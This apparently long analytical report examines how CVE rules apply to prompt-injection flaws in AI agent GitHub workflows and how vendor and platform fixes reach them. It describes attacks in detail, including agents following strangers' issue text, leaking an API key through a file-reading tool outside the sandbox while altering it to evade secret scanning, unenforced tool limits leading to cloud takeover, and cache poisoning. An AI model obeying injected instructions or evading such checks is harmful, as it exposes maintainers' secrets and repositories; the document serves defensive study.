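These two cases don't settle how a CNA will decide the next request. It has to determine whether the flaw is in a product, whose product it is, and whether copies of the same mistake count as one vulnerability or many. The CVE Program has rules for these decisions, but it wrote them with ordinary software in mind, and they sometimes produce odd results for agentic workflows.

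### The nnU-Net record

The official record of CVE-2026-44246, the CVE Program's *nnU-Net* (2026), describes a mistake made almost entirely in settings. Anthropic's claude-code-action has an option for naming users who may start the agent without write access. nnU-Net's maintainers set it to whoever had just opened the issue, so anyone who opened an issue could start the agent. The workflow then put the issue's title and text into the prompt and ran Claude with commands for commenting on the issue and changing its labels. The record doesn't mention any fault in nnU-Net's own code or in Anthropic's action.

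GitHub rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10, or high, although the most likely result of an attack is a strange comment or a wrong label. GitHub rated the damage itself as low, but attacks score much higher on this scale when anyone can launch them remotely without a maintainer's help. GitHub also judged that the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component, and without that judgement the score would be 6.5, or medium.

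The record also assigns the flaw to a class in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. GitHub chose CWE-1427, which covers untrusted input that reaches a language model's prompt without adequate protection. NVD's *CVE-2026-44246 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the broader CWE-74, which concerns special characters or other elements that a later component misreads. CWE-74 fits this flaw badly, because an attacker can steer Claude with ordinary sentences. Anyone who uses NVD's classification to count prompt injection flaws will miss this one.

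The xtuner case, CVE-2026-42848, looks similar. Wang and colleagues report that comment text reached the prompt of claude-code-action and that the maintainers fixed the workflow. But a search turns up no public record under that number, so other maintainers can't use the ID to learn about the flaw. The number may well be genuine, because a CNA can reserve an ID long before it publishes a record. Still, the researchers made the ID public in May, and under the CVE Program's rules a CNA should publish the record within 72 hours of learning that someone else has disclosed the ID.

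### Why "fixed in 2.4.1" misleads

According to the nnU-Net record, the flaw affects versions before 2.4.1 and is fixed in 2.4.1. But piwheels' release list for the library, *nnunetv2*, dates version 2.4.1 to 18 April 2024, about ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code. Since the flaw is in a workflow that runs Claude, earlier versions can't contain it and 2.4.1 can't fix it. The current version in May 2026 was 2.7.0. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in GitHub Agentic Workflows Threatens Software Supply Chain Security*, an alert from the security company Rescana, repeats the range but adds that no patched version existed on 28 April 2026. The range and the lack of a patch can't both be right, since 2.4.1 was two years old by then.

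Even a correct version number would have misled most readers. People install nnU-Net to analyse medical scans, and installing it doesn't run the workflow in its repository. GitHub runs that workflow from the file on the main branch when someone opens an issue in the repository. A hospital using version 2.3.1 was never exposed to this flaw, and updating the library would not have fixed it.

Databases then pass the number on. OSV's *CVE-2026-44246* (2026) turns the range into a list of 13 affected versions, from 1.1.2 to 2.4. A scanner that relies on this list will warn someone who has an old copy of the library, even though the flaw is harmless to them, but may not warn someone who copied the workflow file into a project that doesn't use nnU-Net.

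*CVE-2026-44246*, an AI-generated page from the security company SentinelOne, has the same problem. Its first instruction is to upgrade nnU-Net to 2.4.1 or later. It also calls the flaw remote code execution, although the official record mentions only control over comments and labels. Readers who stop at the first instruction will miss the useful advice further down, which is to replace any local copy of the workflow file and to restrict who can start the agent.

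Other workflow flaws are also hard to match to release versions. The workflows of PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, left the job's token in a file. ZeroPath found that release 4.5.140 lacked the change the advisory recommends, although the main branch had it. A workflow in a third project, wenxian, pasted comment text into a shell command, with no AI involved. The advisory for that flaw covers versions up to 0.3.1, but OSV's *GHSA-r4fj-r33x-8v88* (2026) explains that every current version is affected because the workflow is in the main branch.

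A CVE record must name a product, but the CVE Program doesn't require library versions, and a record can identify what is affected by date or component. GitHub could have written a better record by naming nnU-Net's workflow file and the dates between which the flaw was present. CNAs should correct records that are materially wrong, so GitHub could still make this change.

### What counts as a vulnerability

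The current CNA rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. They use "must" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, and most of the rules that matter here are recommendations. Two CNAs can therefore follow them in good faith and reach different answers.

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It adds "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Configuration flaws fit the second part well, because everybody would expect a project to bar strangers from posting in its name, though few projects write this down. They fit the first part less easily, because a workflow file isn't obviously a product.

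Insecure defaults were a contested subject for some time. In minutes from January, the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, listed as a future topic a vote on letting CNAs assign IDs for them. Rule 4.1.3 now recommends treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, though it warns that such decisions are complicated and likely to cause disputes. Its sub-rules distinguish several situations:

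- A CNA should count a default that allows direct exploitation, or one whose effect on security is surprising or poorly documented (4.1.3.2 and 4.1.3.3).
- It may decline to count a default that is consistently well documented and widely known (4.1.3.4).
- It should not count a well-documented change from the default that an authorised user made (4.1.3.5).
- If the supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, the CNA should accept that there was one (4.1.3.6).

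The third item is the strongest support in the rules for vendors who hold operators responsible. OpenAI documents the setting that opens codex-action to everyone, and an operator has to choose it. A CNA that follows 4.1.3.5 would not assign codex-action a CVE ID just because an operator chose that setting.

Under rule 4.1.6, getting past a defence that is imperfect by nature should not count as a vulnerability by itself, unless the defence is "fundamentally ineffective" or has a specific implementation flaw. A model's training to refuse malicious instructions is surely one of these imperfect defences. In the GitLost case, the researcher probably wouldn't get an ID for discovering that one extra word got past the model's refusal. He would have a better case for the lack of a rule against publicly posting text from private repositories. A sentence in the prompt that tells the model to ignore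 attacks is more debatable, since one could argue that it is fundamentally ineffective.

Two further rules favour assignment. Under 4.2.3, a CNA must not decide solely by the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence. A CNA can refuse an ID because there is no product or because the operator changed a documented setting, but not only because an AI agent is involved. Under 4.4.3, a CNA that still can't decide after an honest effort should assign the ID, so that people can refer to the problem by name while they debate it.

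Applied to agentic workflows, these rules and the ones on counting lead to roughly the following results:

| Where the flaw is | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| One repository's own workflow | One ID if the maintainer calls it a vulnerability, otherwise probably none | Whether the CNA regards the repository or the action as the product |
| An official template and its copies | One ID for all of them | Whether maintainers have rewritten the faulty part |
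| Separate workflows that misuse the same action | One ID for each | Whether a safe way to use the action exists |
| An action with a permissive default | One ID for the action | How well the vendor documented the default |

### One repository's own workflow

Whether the nnU-Net flaw should receive a CVE ID depends on which product the CNA considers affected. If the product is claude-code-action, nnU-Net's maintainers were authorised users who changed a setting, and rule 4.1.3.5 advises against an ID. If the product is the nnU-Net repository, the maintainers were its supplier and published the workflow as part of it. Rule 4.1.1 then applies, under which a CNA should agree with a supplier who finds a vulnerability in its own product.

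GitHub evidently took the second view three months before version 4.2.0 took effect, and the CVE Program doesn't apply rule changes to existing IDs. A similar request today could conflict with the expanded guidance on settings, but rule 4.1.1 would still support a maintainer who asks for an ID.

A finder has a much weaker case when the maintainer disagrees. OpenAI, for example, could say that it opened its issue labeller to everyone on purpose. The likely harm is only a wrong label. Under rule 4.1.2, a CNA shouldn't count behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability, so the labeller would probably not get an ID.

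Rule 4.2.2.2 also recommends an ID when people other than the CNA and the supplier must act or assess a risk. After nnU-Net's maintainers repaired their file, the library's users had nothing left to do. Cline's flawed workflow led to a tampered release, so its users had to act. An ID for a workflow is most useful when the workflow can affect what the project releases.

Companies' private workflows don't qualify, because CNAs should not assign IDs to products that were never publicly available. This rule excludes the internal setups where an agent may have access to the most valuable code.

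The number of IDs is a fairly weak objection to assigning them. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast about 70,000 new CVE IDs for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Even if each of the 496 flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed got its own ID, they would add only about 0.7%. The extra records would be a nuisance mainly if they had misleading version ranges like nnU-Net's.

### A template and its copies

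Under rule 4.2.13, a CNA must not assign more than one ID when several products are vulnerable because they share the same code. The 93 workflows that still contained GitHub's old template for summarising issues fit this description, so they should share one ID.

Each maintainer can fix a copy without waiting for the others, just as they can when many programs have copied a faulty library into their own code. Rule 4.2.13 exists for such cases, and as a "must" it is stronger than rule 4.2.11, a "should" that recommends separate IDs for flaws that people can fix independently.

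The result changes if the maintainers wrote their workflows separately. Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, the CNA must assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation. The corrected template shows that GitHub's ai-inference can be used securely. Apart from the 93 copies, about 300 of the confirmed flaws involve ai-inference. A strict reader could demand an ID for each of these that is not a copy of something else, if each workflow counts as a product.

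Giving one ID to the most widely copied mistake and hundreds to scattered ones makes some sense, though it seems strange. With a single ID for the template, 93 maintainers could search for the same name and apply the same repair. The scattered mistakes need separate IDs because each needs its own description.

Maintainers often edit what they copy, and a partly rewritten workflow could raise two doubts for which the CNA rules give opposite answers. A CNA that isn't sure whether two flaws are independently fixable should assign one ID (4.2.12), but a CNA that isn't sure whether two products share the vulnerable code should assign different IDs (4.2.13).

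Wang and colleagues marked CVE IDs as pending for seven flaws in six repositories. Three of these flaws are in the summary.yml files of IsItPayday, PgStudio and SeriesScape, and GitHub's template has the same filename. If these files are copies of the old template, giving their flaws separate IDs would break rule 4.2.13.

No CVE ID turns up for IsItPayday, as expected under the rule on shared code. But none turns up for lazyjournal either, and its two pending flaws are in workflows with other names. GitHub may have declined the IsItPayday request because of the rule, or the maintainer may never have completed the request, so the missing ID is weak evidence that anyone applied the rule.

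### An action with a permissive default

The rules work best when the flaw is in the action. Suppose a vendor publishes an action that, by default, lets anyone start it and gives the agent a token with write access. Rule 4.1.3.3 recommends an ID because these defaults allow direct exploitation. The action is one product with one supplier, and its version numbers match those in operators' workflow files.

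It is less clear whether flaws in real actions qualify for a CVE ID. Google's run-gemini-cli originally had no default check on who could start it, but an operator still had to write a workflow that passed a stranger's text to the agent. CNAs might disagree about whether that is a default that allows exploitation or an operator's mistake. Anthropic could cite rule 4.1.3.4 and the warning in its documentation for the security reviewer, but the rule requires consistent documentation, and Anthropic's example doesn't follow the warning.

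The rules may also encourage vendors to add a warning instead of tightening a default, though operators would usually be better off with the tighter default. A vendor who tightens a default in response to a report comes close to conceding a vulnerability under 4.1.3.6, whereas adding a prominent warning moves the vendor closer to the exemption in 4.1.3.4.

GitHub has already assigned IDs for unsafe settings in AI software. LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models, always allowed downloaded models to run their own code, and users couldn't turn this off. OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* classifies the flaw partly as CWE-1188, the category for insecure defaults. The case for assigning an ID is slightly easier here than for a true default, which users can change.

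That setting also has a second ID, *CVE-2026-46432*. OSV's record describes the same fixed value in several places where LMDeploy loads models. Both records list the same versions and severity score. Two IDs may be justified, for example if the developers could fix the places separately. But if GitHub can assign two IDs to one setting in one product, counts for hundreds of workflow files are unlikely to be consistent.

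SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55158* describes a flaw in conflibot, a bot without AI that checks pull requests for conflicts. Conflibot put the name of an outsider's branch directly into a shell command. In the documentation, the vendor told maintainers to use a trigger that also exposes a token with write access and the project's secrets. The ID belongs to conflibot, which seems right because an operator who followed the instructions exactly would have been vulnerable.

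### Who makes the decision

The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an ID. That CNA is often the vendor, so it may be the first to decide whether its own default is a vulnerability.

A finder can challenge a refusal, but the procedure depends on whether the flaw is public. If it is, and the CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organisation that supervises CNAs must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must have a different CNA assign the ID within a further 72 hours. If the flaw is still private and the CNA denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder must use a dispute process. Researchers who want an ID therefore have some reason to publish early, which can expose workflows that are still running to attack.

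Version 4.2.0 also added a requirement that CNAs offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict what is needed to assign it and publish the record. A CNA that doesn't offer one loses its right to decide first. This could help a researcher whose only way to reach a vendor is a bug bounty with a confidentiality clause.

Some of the 502 CNAs that existed at the end of March 2026 publish their own criteria. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns IDs for projects in Erlang and related languages, requires the flaw to be in publicly released software, not just in a development branch. It also says a flaw may not qualify if an attack depends on someone ignoring warnings or misconfiguring the application. A workflow like nnU-Net's would probably fail both tests. The same mistake could therefore get an ID in a project that applies through GitHub but not in an Elixir project that applies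 through the foundation.

### The Novee findings

In August 2026, Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex that started with a public GitHub issue. They look like the nnU-Net case, in which an agent also followed an issue written by a stranger. But the resulting IDs, CVE-2026-54316 for Claude Code and CVE-2026-12537 for Gemini CLI, cover flaws in the products.

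The settings help explain the difference. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, running their default configurations. The vendors therefore couldn't blame an operator for changing a documented setting. A fault in the agent itself also affects others who run the same version, and they can check their version against a published range.

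The attack on Claude Code ran commands on the machine that handled the workflow, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. This could have exposed keys and let an attacker change the repository. Attackers could also use a later flaw to steal data by hiding it in requests to a repository they controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Gemini CLI flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

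The vulnerabilities in a series of patches and bypasses like this are hard to count. Under rule 4.2.8, a CNA may treat what an incomplete fix leaves open as a new vulnerability or keep it under the old ID. If the new attack only gets past an imperfect filter, the CNA may assign no ID under rule 4.1.6. An operator who has installed the fix for one ID can't assume it stops every attack of the same kind, and the number of IDs is a poor measure of how many attacks there were.

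The lack of CVE IDs for the three Comment and Control flaws is also harder to justify given the contrast with nnU-Net, since at least two of the three were in a vendor's own product.

### The working group's playbook and the pilot for AI companies

The CVE Program's AI Working Group was already drafting guidance for AI in January 2025. By the autumn it had a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should receive CVE IDs, with prompt injection as one of the main subjects, according to the CVE Board's October 2025 minutes. The group thought that most problems arise in the applications built around AI models rather than in the models themselves.

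That view fits the cases here, because a workflow that calls an agent is an application of a model, but a CNA still has to decide whether one project's workflow is a product. The rules that took effect ten months later don't mention prompt injection or agents. Board members also supported publishing case studies of real assignments. The nnU-Net record would make a good case study, because the programme would have to explain which product was affected and what the record should have listed instead of "2.4.1".

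A separate pilot would let leading AI companies assign IDs for flaws they find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial, followed by a review. Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a person check each finding. They may not assign an ID if the supplier is itself a CNA, so one AI company couldn't use the pilot to assign an ID for a flaw in the product of another AI company that is a CNA.

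For suppliers that aren't CNAs, which include most small open-source projects, a pilot participant may assign an ID and publish the record 72 hours after making contact if no other CNA has done so. A maintainer who never answers could then no longer prevent a finder from getting an ID. But if companies treated the 72 hours as a deadline, they could publish records of unrepaired workflows, which mostly help attackers. The pilot tells participants to notify maintainers before publishing and to avoid exposing flaws that have no fix, so they would have good reason to wait.

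Another rule covers unlikely deployments. Participants are not to assign an ID if the setup that lets untrusted input reach a flaw is unsupported or has no real importance for security, even if nothing technical prevents that setup. The rule makes sense for AI tools that can produce endless theoretical findings. But a vendor could also use it to argue that a documented warning makes a risky setup unsupported. Anthropic, for example, might argue this about running its security reviewer on strangers' pull requests.

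The rule should matter much less for a flaw in one project's workflow. A researcher has to guess whether anyone really uses a library in the dangerous way, but a workflow file is itself the dangerous deployment, and the researcher can usually look up whether it has run recently. The pilot also suggests questions that companies could put to their models, including whether the real problem is that a function "should not have been exposed in the default configuration". That is the right question to ask about an action, which would often qualify for an ID under the rules if the answer is yes.

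The pilot covers who may assign IDs and does not change the definition of a vulnerability. The same is true of the Cloud Security Alliance's proposed CNA for agentic AI, which would have to follow the same rules on products and settings.

### What an ID does for a defender

The main benefit of an ID is a shared name. A maintainer who hears about CVE-2026-44246 can find a public description of the exact setting that went wrong and check whether their own workflow has it. A researcher who finds the same mistake elsewhere can point to the record when a maintainer doubts that the flaw is real. Both uses depend on the description, so they work even though the record's version range is wrong.

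Automatic matching is useful mainly when the fault is in a product. A company with a list of its installed software can look up which machines run an affected version of Claude Code or Gemini CLI, but few such lists include the settings in a workflow file. Filing the flaw under a different category helps only a little. GCVE's *GHSA-r4fj-r33x-8v88* (2026) lists the wenxian flaw under "GitHub Actions", which should prevent false alarms for people who only install the software, but it names only the one repository and not copies of its workflow.

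Severity scores can also confuse people who don't run the repository. A flaw in PraisonAI's Claude workflow has an ID and a severity score of 10. Halo Security's *PraisonAI Claude GitHub Actions Workflow Command Injection* rates the same flaw 1 out of 5 for how likely it is to be exposed to the internet, because it is in a build process rather than a running service. The low rating offers some reassurance to people who only install PraisonAI, but not to the repository's owner, because the file runs in the owner's project.

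A CVE ID also doesn't indicate whether the owner has replaced the secrets the agent could have leaked. Other maintainers who use claude-code-action can check most quickly by searching their workflow files for the option `allowed_non_write_users` and seeing which users it allows.

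## How far platform-wide fixes reach

A maintainer who finds a risky option in a workflow file still has to edit the file. Vendors and platforms can spare maintainers this work by changing something that workflows load or depend on every time they run. The number of workflows such a change reaches depends mostly on how the faulty part got into them.

### What updates by itself

| Where the fault is | When a correction takes effect |
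|---|---|
| A hosted service | At once, for everyone |
| An action called by a moving tag | On the first run after the publisher moves the tag |
| An action pinned to an exact version | When someone edits the workflow file |
| Text copied from a template | When the owner hears of the correction and copies it too |
| A permission granted by a setup script | When the owner finds the permission and narrows it |

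A workflow often combines several of these. For example, each copy of GitHub's old template for summarising issues is copied text that calls the ai-inference action by a moving tag, and that action relied on a hosted service, GitHub Models.

GitHub Models gave workflows access to language models from several companies. GitHub shut it down for every customer on 30 July 2026, having announced the date four weeks earlier and scheduled short outages on 16 and 23 July as a warning (GitHub, 2026). Willison (2026), a programmer, missed the news and found out on 9 August, when one of his workflows failed.

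According to Willison, GitHub gave no reason for the shutdown. The shutdown has probably disabled more flawed agentic workflows than any deliberate repair. Of the 496 flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed, 393 involve ai-inference, which GitHub describes as a way to use models from GitHub Models. A workflow that calls the retired service gets an error instead of an answer that an outsider could influence, and GitHub normally skips the remaining steps of the job. The study predates the shutdown, and some maintainers may have connected their workflows to another provider, so it is unclear how many of the 393 flaws can still be exploited.

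The shutdown also ended the legitimate summaries and labels, and it left the faulty lines in the files. A maintainer who connects a new model but keeps the old script brings the flaw back. GitHub suggests Copilot as one replacement, and workflows can now run Copilot's command-line agent with the job's own token, according to GitHub's changelog. That switch replaces a model that only returned text with an agent that can run commands, which could make the workflow easier to abuse than before.

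Moving tags also deliver repairs quickly, but an attacker who hijacks an action can use them to reach just as many projects. GitHub (2026) cites this danger as a reason to move away from them. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to block any workflow that calls an action without naming an exact commit (GitHub, 2025). In March 2026, GitHub announced plans for a list in each workflow file that would fix the exact version of every action the workflow uses, including actions that other actions call.

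These measures protect projects from hijacked actions, but they also leave more repairs waiting for a maintainer. GitHub's Dependabot can help by proposing updates. Since July 2026, it has proposed security updates immediately but held back ordinary updates until a release is at least three days old, according to GitHub's overview of its recent changes. But Dependabot identifies security updates by their published advisories, so if a vendor fixes a flaw without publishing an advisory, the fix is delayed like an ordinary update.

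### GitHub's summary template

The template, summary.yml, is one of the starter workflows GitHub publishes for maintainers to copy. It posted a model's summary of each new issue as a comment.

The flaw was in the last step, where GitHub Actions inserted the model's answer between quotation marks in a shell command before the shell read it. If the answer contained a matching quotation mark, the quoted text ended early and the shell could treat the rest as commands. An outsider who influenced the answer could run commands with a token that could change issues. An ordinary apostrophe could also break the command, so some maintainers may have noticed that the workflow was unreliable without realising it was unsafe.

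The step already stored the answer in a variable, but the command didn't use it. GitHub corrected the command in late February 2026 to use the variable, and any maintainer could make the same one-line change.

The correction didn't change the 93 copies that Wang and colleagues found in other people's repositories. They reported the flaw to the owners and recommended the corrected template. By the time of the paper, seven of the maintainers who had replied had a file named summary.yml, and six of them had fixed it. Even if all six files were copies of the template, they make up only about 6% of the 93, although other maintainers may have fixed theirs without replying.

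Five months after the correction, the shutdown of GitHub Models presumably stopped most of the remaining copies.

### Repeated repairs to Gemini

Google has fixed its Gemini tools several times, but each time some of the risk was in files or permissions that an update could not change.

Google corrected gemini-scheduled-triage.yml, the example whose script could relabel the wrong issue, after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw. A new release of run-gemini-cli could not repair the 100 or more workflows that used the example or a close variant, because the faulty script was in the workflow files themselves.

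The researchers also asked for a default check on who triggers a workflow, but it would probably not have protected this example. The workflow runs on a schedule, so no stranger triggers it, but it still reads issues that strangers have written.

Pillar Security's *My Agentic Trust Issues* describes a different flaw, which the company reported to Google on 16 April 2026. Google's own workflows ran Gemini CLI in "yolo" mode, in which the agent uses tools without asking for approval. In that mode, Gemini CLI ignored the operator's list of permitted tools. SecurityWeek reports that Google released Gemini CLI 0.39.1 on 24 April to enforce the list and also updated run-gemini-cli.

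That fix missed workflows in Google's own repository, as Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* explained in August. The workflows still listed the allowed tools under an older name, coreTools, but Gemini CLI now looked for the list under tools.core. It found no list there and allowed every tool. An operator who read the file would have thought the agent could only read files and print text, but it could run any command.

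The machine that ran the agent also held a credential file for Google Cloud. Pillar showed how an attacker could use the file to gain editing rights over the whole cloud project. Google said the project was a sandbox used only for sorting Gemini CLI issues. For its test, Pillar had relaxed the agent's instructions so that Gemini would reliably attempt the attack. The test is good evidence that the tool limits had failed, but it doesn't show how often Gemini would follow a stranger's commands under the original instructions.

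The permission that let Pillar take over the project came from a setup script that Google publishes for run-gemini-cli users. Other people who followed Google's instructions may have granted the same permission in more important projects.

Pillar reported the problem on 11 June 2026. Google made its first fixes by 17 June and confirmed on 14 August that the repair was complete. It tightened the way Gemini CLI limits tools, stopped the agent from reading the credential file, and corrected the setup script so the permission covers only one account. The tighter tool limits can reach other workflows through an update. The corrected script doesn't help anyone who ran the old version, because the excessive permission remains in their cloud project until they narrow it. Pillar doesn't estimate how many people this affects.

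Gemini CLI would have been safer if it had refused to start when it didn't recognise a setting. Some workflows would have failed after the setting's name changed, but their operators would have known something was wrong. Instead, the workflows kept running and appeared to have a protection that no longer worked.

### The file-reading tool in Claude Code

Anthropic had prepared for operators who let outsiders start claude-code-action. When they do, the action automatically runs shell commands in a sandbox and removes secrets from the commands' environment. This is a sensible design because operators who choose the risky setting get the extra protection without having to know about it.

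Microsoft found that the protection did not cover the tool Claude uses to read files. That tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main process, which still held the project's Anthropic key. Microsoft's researchers got Claude to open a system file that lists the process's environment variables, including the key.

GitHub also hides known kinds of credentials in places such as issues, pull requests and logs. Its scanner missed the key in this case because Claude had altered it before printing it.

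Anthropic closed the gap on 5 May 2026 with Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks access to several sensitive system files regardless of the operator's settings. The fix applies to every workflow that runs the new version, and maintainers don't have to change their prompts or permissions. But it blocks only one way of reading the key. The agent may still have more tools than it needs, and the patches and bypasses related to Novee's findings suggest that researchers will find other gaps. Microsoft therefore advises operators to use a separate key for each workflow and watch for unusual use, so that a leaked key does less damage.

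### GitHub's changes to its defaults

Every workflow in GitHub Actions runs on GitHub's service, so GitHub can change rules that no vendor controls. Its main changes since 2023 differ widely in whether they cover existing repositories:

| Change | Existing repositories | Opting out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only token by default (February 2023) | Not covered | Owners can restore write access |
| Workflow file always comes from the default branch for pull_request_target (December 2025) | Covered | GitHub announced no opt-out |
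| The checkout action refuses some outside code (June 2026) | Covered if they use a moving tag for a supported version | Maintainers can add a named option |
| Rules on who and what may start workflows (June 2026) | Covered only if an administrator sets rules | Not needed, because the rules are optional |
| Read-only cache for events outsiders can trigger (June 2026) | Covered | GitHub announced no opt-out |
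| Hold on suspicious runs (July 2026) | Covered if public and on GitHub.com | No general opt-out announced, but a collaborator can approve a held run |

In its announcements, GitHub does not report adoption for any of these changes, how many workflows each one protected or broke, or how many maintainers opted out. Researchers could estimate some of this, for instance by searching public workflow files for the option that turns off the new checkout protection.

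The 2023 change to default token permissions has the shortest reach. GitHub (2023) called the old default too permissive but did not change any existing repositories. New repositories in an organisation inherit its setting, so an organisation that kept the old default continued to pass it on. OnMSFT reports that many workflows still have full write access because of default settings, though it gives no figure. The default also has no effect when a workflow file sets its own permissions. The summary template set its own, so a read-only default would not have prevented its flaw.

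Two of the later changes concern pull_request_target, a trigger that runs a workflow on an outsider's pull request with access to the project's secrets. Before December 2025, GitHub could take the workflow file from any branch the pull request targeted, so a project whose maintainer had fixed the file on the main branch could still be attacked through a forgotten branch with the old version.

Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always used the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). The change completed repairs that maintainers thought they had already made. It also broke some rules that control which branches can use which secrets, so some maintainers had to update their settings. A commenter in GitHub's discussion of the change says he reported the problem in December 2021.

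In June 2026, GitHub changed checkout, the action that copies a repository onto the machine running the job. Version 7 refuses to fetch an outsider's unreviewed code in pull_request_target workflows and some related ones. Socket notes that GitHub's security researchers had warned about this danger in 2021.

GitHub (2026) also promised to add the protection to older supported versions. It postponed the change from 16 July, but workflows that used moving tags had received it by the end of July, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). Workflows pinned to an exact version still need an edit. Maintainers who need to fetch outside code can add the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` option, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

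The new checkout rule does little for most flawed agentic workflows because most of the confirmed flaws start with issue text. The text of an issue or pull request reaches the prompt with the event that starts the workflow, so an attacker doesn't need the checkout step. The rule can help when an outsider hides instructions for an agent in a file within a pull request, as in *GitInject*, but only if the workflow uses one of the triggers the rule covers. GitHub also warns that the rule doesn't cover scripts that fetch the code in another way, or workflows triggered by comments.

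Administrators can do more with the optional rules that GitHub (2026) introduced in June. They can ban pull_request_target across a whole organisation, or limit which people and programs may start workflows. A trial mode shows what a rule would block before it takes effect. GitHub has since moved the feature from preview to general availability, according to its changelog. One rule can protect hundreds of repositories from a mistake in a single workflow file, but an administrator has to recognise the danger and set the rule.

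The automatic hold that GitHub introduced on 28 July applies only to runs that GitHub identifies as potentially malicious, so it is much narrower than a proposal to make every outsider's agent run wait for approval. TechRepublic reports that GitHub designed the hold in response to attackers who used stolen credentials to add malicious workflow files, and that GitHub has not published its detection criteria. GitHub may not flag a run that begins when a stranger opens an ordinary-looking issue and triggers a workflow the maintainers wrote themselves.

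GitHub has also started to log the outbound network traffic of workflow runs in a technical preview, and plans to let operators block it. Blocking would stop an agent from sending a key to an attacker's server, but it would not have stopped Comment and Control, because the agents posted the credentials on GitHub itself.

A March change to GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost case, added the agent's configuration to the summary of each run, according to the changelog relayed in GitHub's *actions Archives* (2026). An operator could notice from the summary that an agent has too much access, but the change doesn't reduce that access.

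### The cache change that helped attackers

A platform-wide change can also make existing workflows less safe, as the attack on Cline showed. The attack depended on replacing files in the cache that Cline's workflows shared. The issue-sorting workflow could add cache entries but lacked permission to delete them, and GitHub doesn't let anyone overwrite existing entries, so an attacker first had to get GitHub to remove the legitimate ones.

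On 20 November 2025, GitHub began removing the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeded its limit, which is 10 GB unless the owner pays for more. An attacker could then fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to remove the real entries, and put altered files in their place, within minutes and in a single run. Khan says the attack was much harder before, when GitHub removed entries only once every 24 hours. He added the technique to his public testing tool in December.

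GitHub had presented the change as a storage improvement, with a headline announcing that the cache could now exceed 10 GB per repository. Cline's maintainers added their vulnerable workflow a month later and had no obvious reason to connect it to the change.

The storage policy was only partly to blame for the attack, because Cline's own settings had given strangers a way to reach the cache. GitHub never meant the old daily clean-up as a security measure, but it had provided some protection. Only GitHub could have noticed that the new policy would weaken that protection.

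GitHub dealt with the underlying problem seven months later. On 26 June 2026, it announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* that workflows can no longer write to the default branch's cache if non-collaborators can trigger the event that starts them. Opening an issue is such an event, so the same attack on Cline's cache would now fail even if the maintainers had left the faulty workflow in place. Affected workflows can still read the cache, and if one tries to write to it, GitHub logs a warning and lets the job continue.

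The new rule depends on the event that triggers the workflow, not on whose text the agent reads, and scheduled workflows keep their write access to the shared cache. An agent like the one in Google's example, which runs on a schedule and reads strangers' issues, could therefore still alter the cache if an attacker got it to run commands. GitHub has since added an optional setting, `cache-mode`, that lets a maintainer limit the cache access of an individual workflow or job. A maintainer who runs a scheduled agent on public issues should use it.

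### What remains with the operator

GitHub can remove a flaw for everyone when it controls the dangerous behaviour and hardly any legitimate workflow needs that behaviour. Few projects want a stranger's issue to change files that a release workflow will load, or an old branch to bring back a flaw they have fixed, so GitHub could prevent both by changing its rules, without asking anyone.

A good next fix would be to stop the checkout action from storing its token on the machine by default. In the *GitInject* experiments, turning off this storage stopped some attacks without disrupting any ordinary task. Some workflows need the stored token to save changes to the repository, so GitHub would have to keep storage as an option.

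Vendors can repair flaws in how an agent enforces its limits. Operators could not reasonably have known that Claude's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, or that Gemini CLI had stopped recognising the name of a setting. Operators can't fully fix these flaws by choosing better settings, though the flaws may look like poor configuration because an outsider reaches the agent through a workflow file.

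The operator still has to decide what the agent is for. GitHub can see that a workflow reads public issues, can open private repositories and may post comments, but it can't tell whether the task requires all three. It could block the combination until the operator explicitly allows it, which would have prevented the GitLost leak if the operator had set up that combination by accident. An operator who then allowed it would be responsible for the result. The same applies to opening an agent to everyone.

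New defaults also can't cancel a leaked key or withdraw access that an old setup script has granted.

There is more hope for copied files, because GitHub hosts both the copies and the original. GitHub could search public repositories for the faulty line from its old summary template and send each owner a pull request correcting it. The owners would still have to accept the change, but they wouldn't need to have heard of prompt injection.

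## Do bug bounties pay for configuration flaws?

A bug bounty is one of the few ways for an outsider to get paid for finding flawed workflows. It pays only if the flaw falls within the programme's published scope. Anthropic, Google, GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI all reward some attacks on AI agents, but they wrote their scopes for their own products, and a configuration flaw is often in a file that belongs to someone else. Scopes also change often, so the date of a rule matters. The revision history in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists ten changes in 2025.

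### When prompt injection earns a reward

None of the five companies pays a finder just for making a model say something odd. GitHub has the most detailed rules. As of November 2026, it rejects reports about Copilot that show only that an outsider's text influenced the output. A report may qualify if the attacker gets past an access rule, exposes data from another repository, or triggers an action without the confirmation it normally needs.

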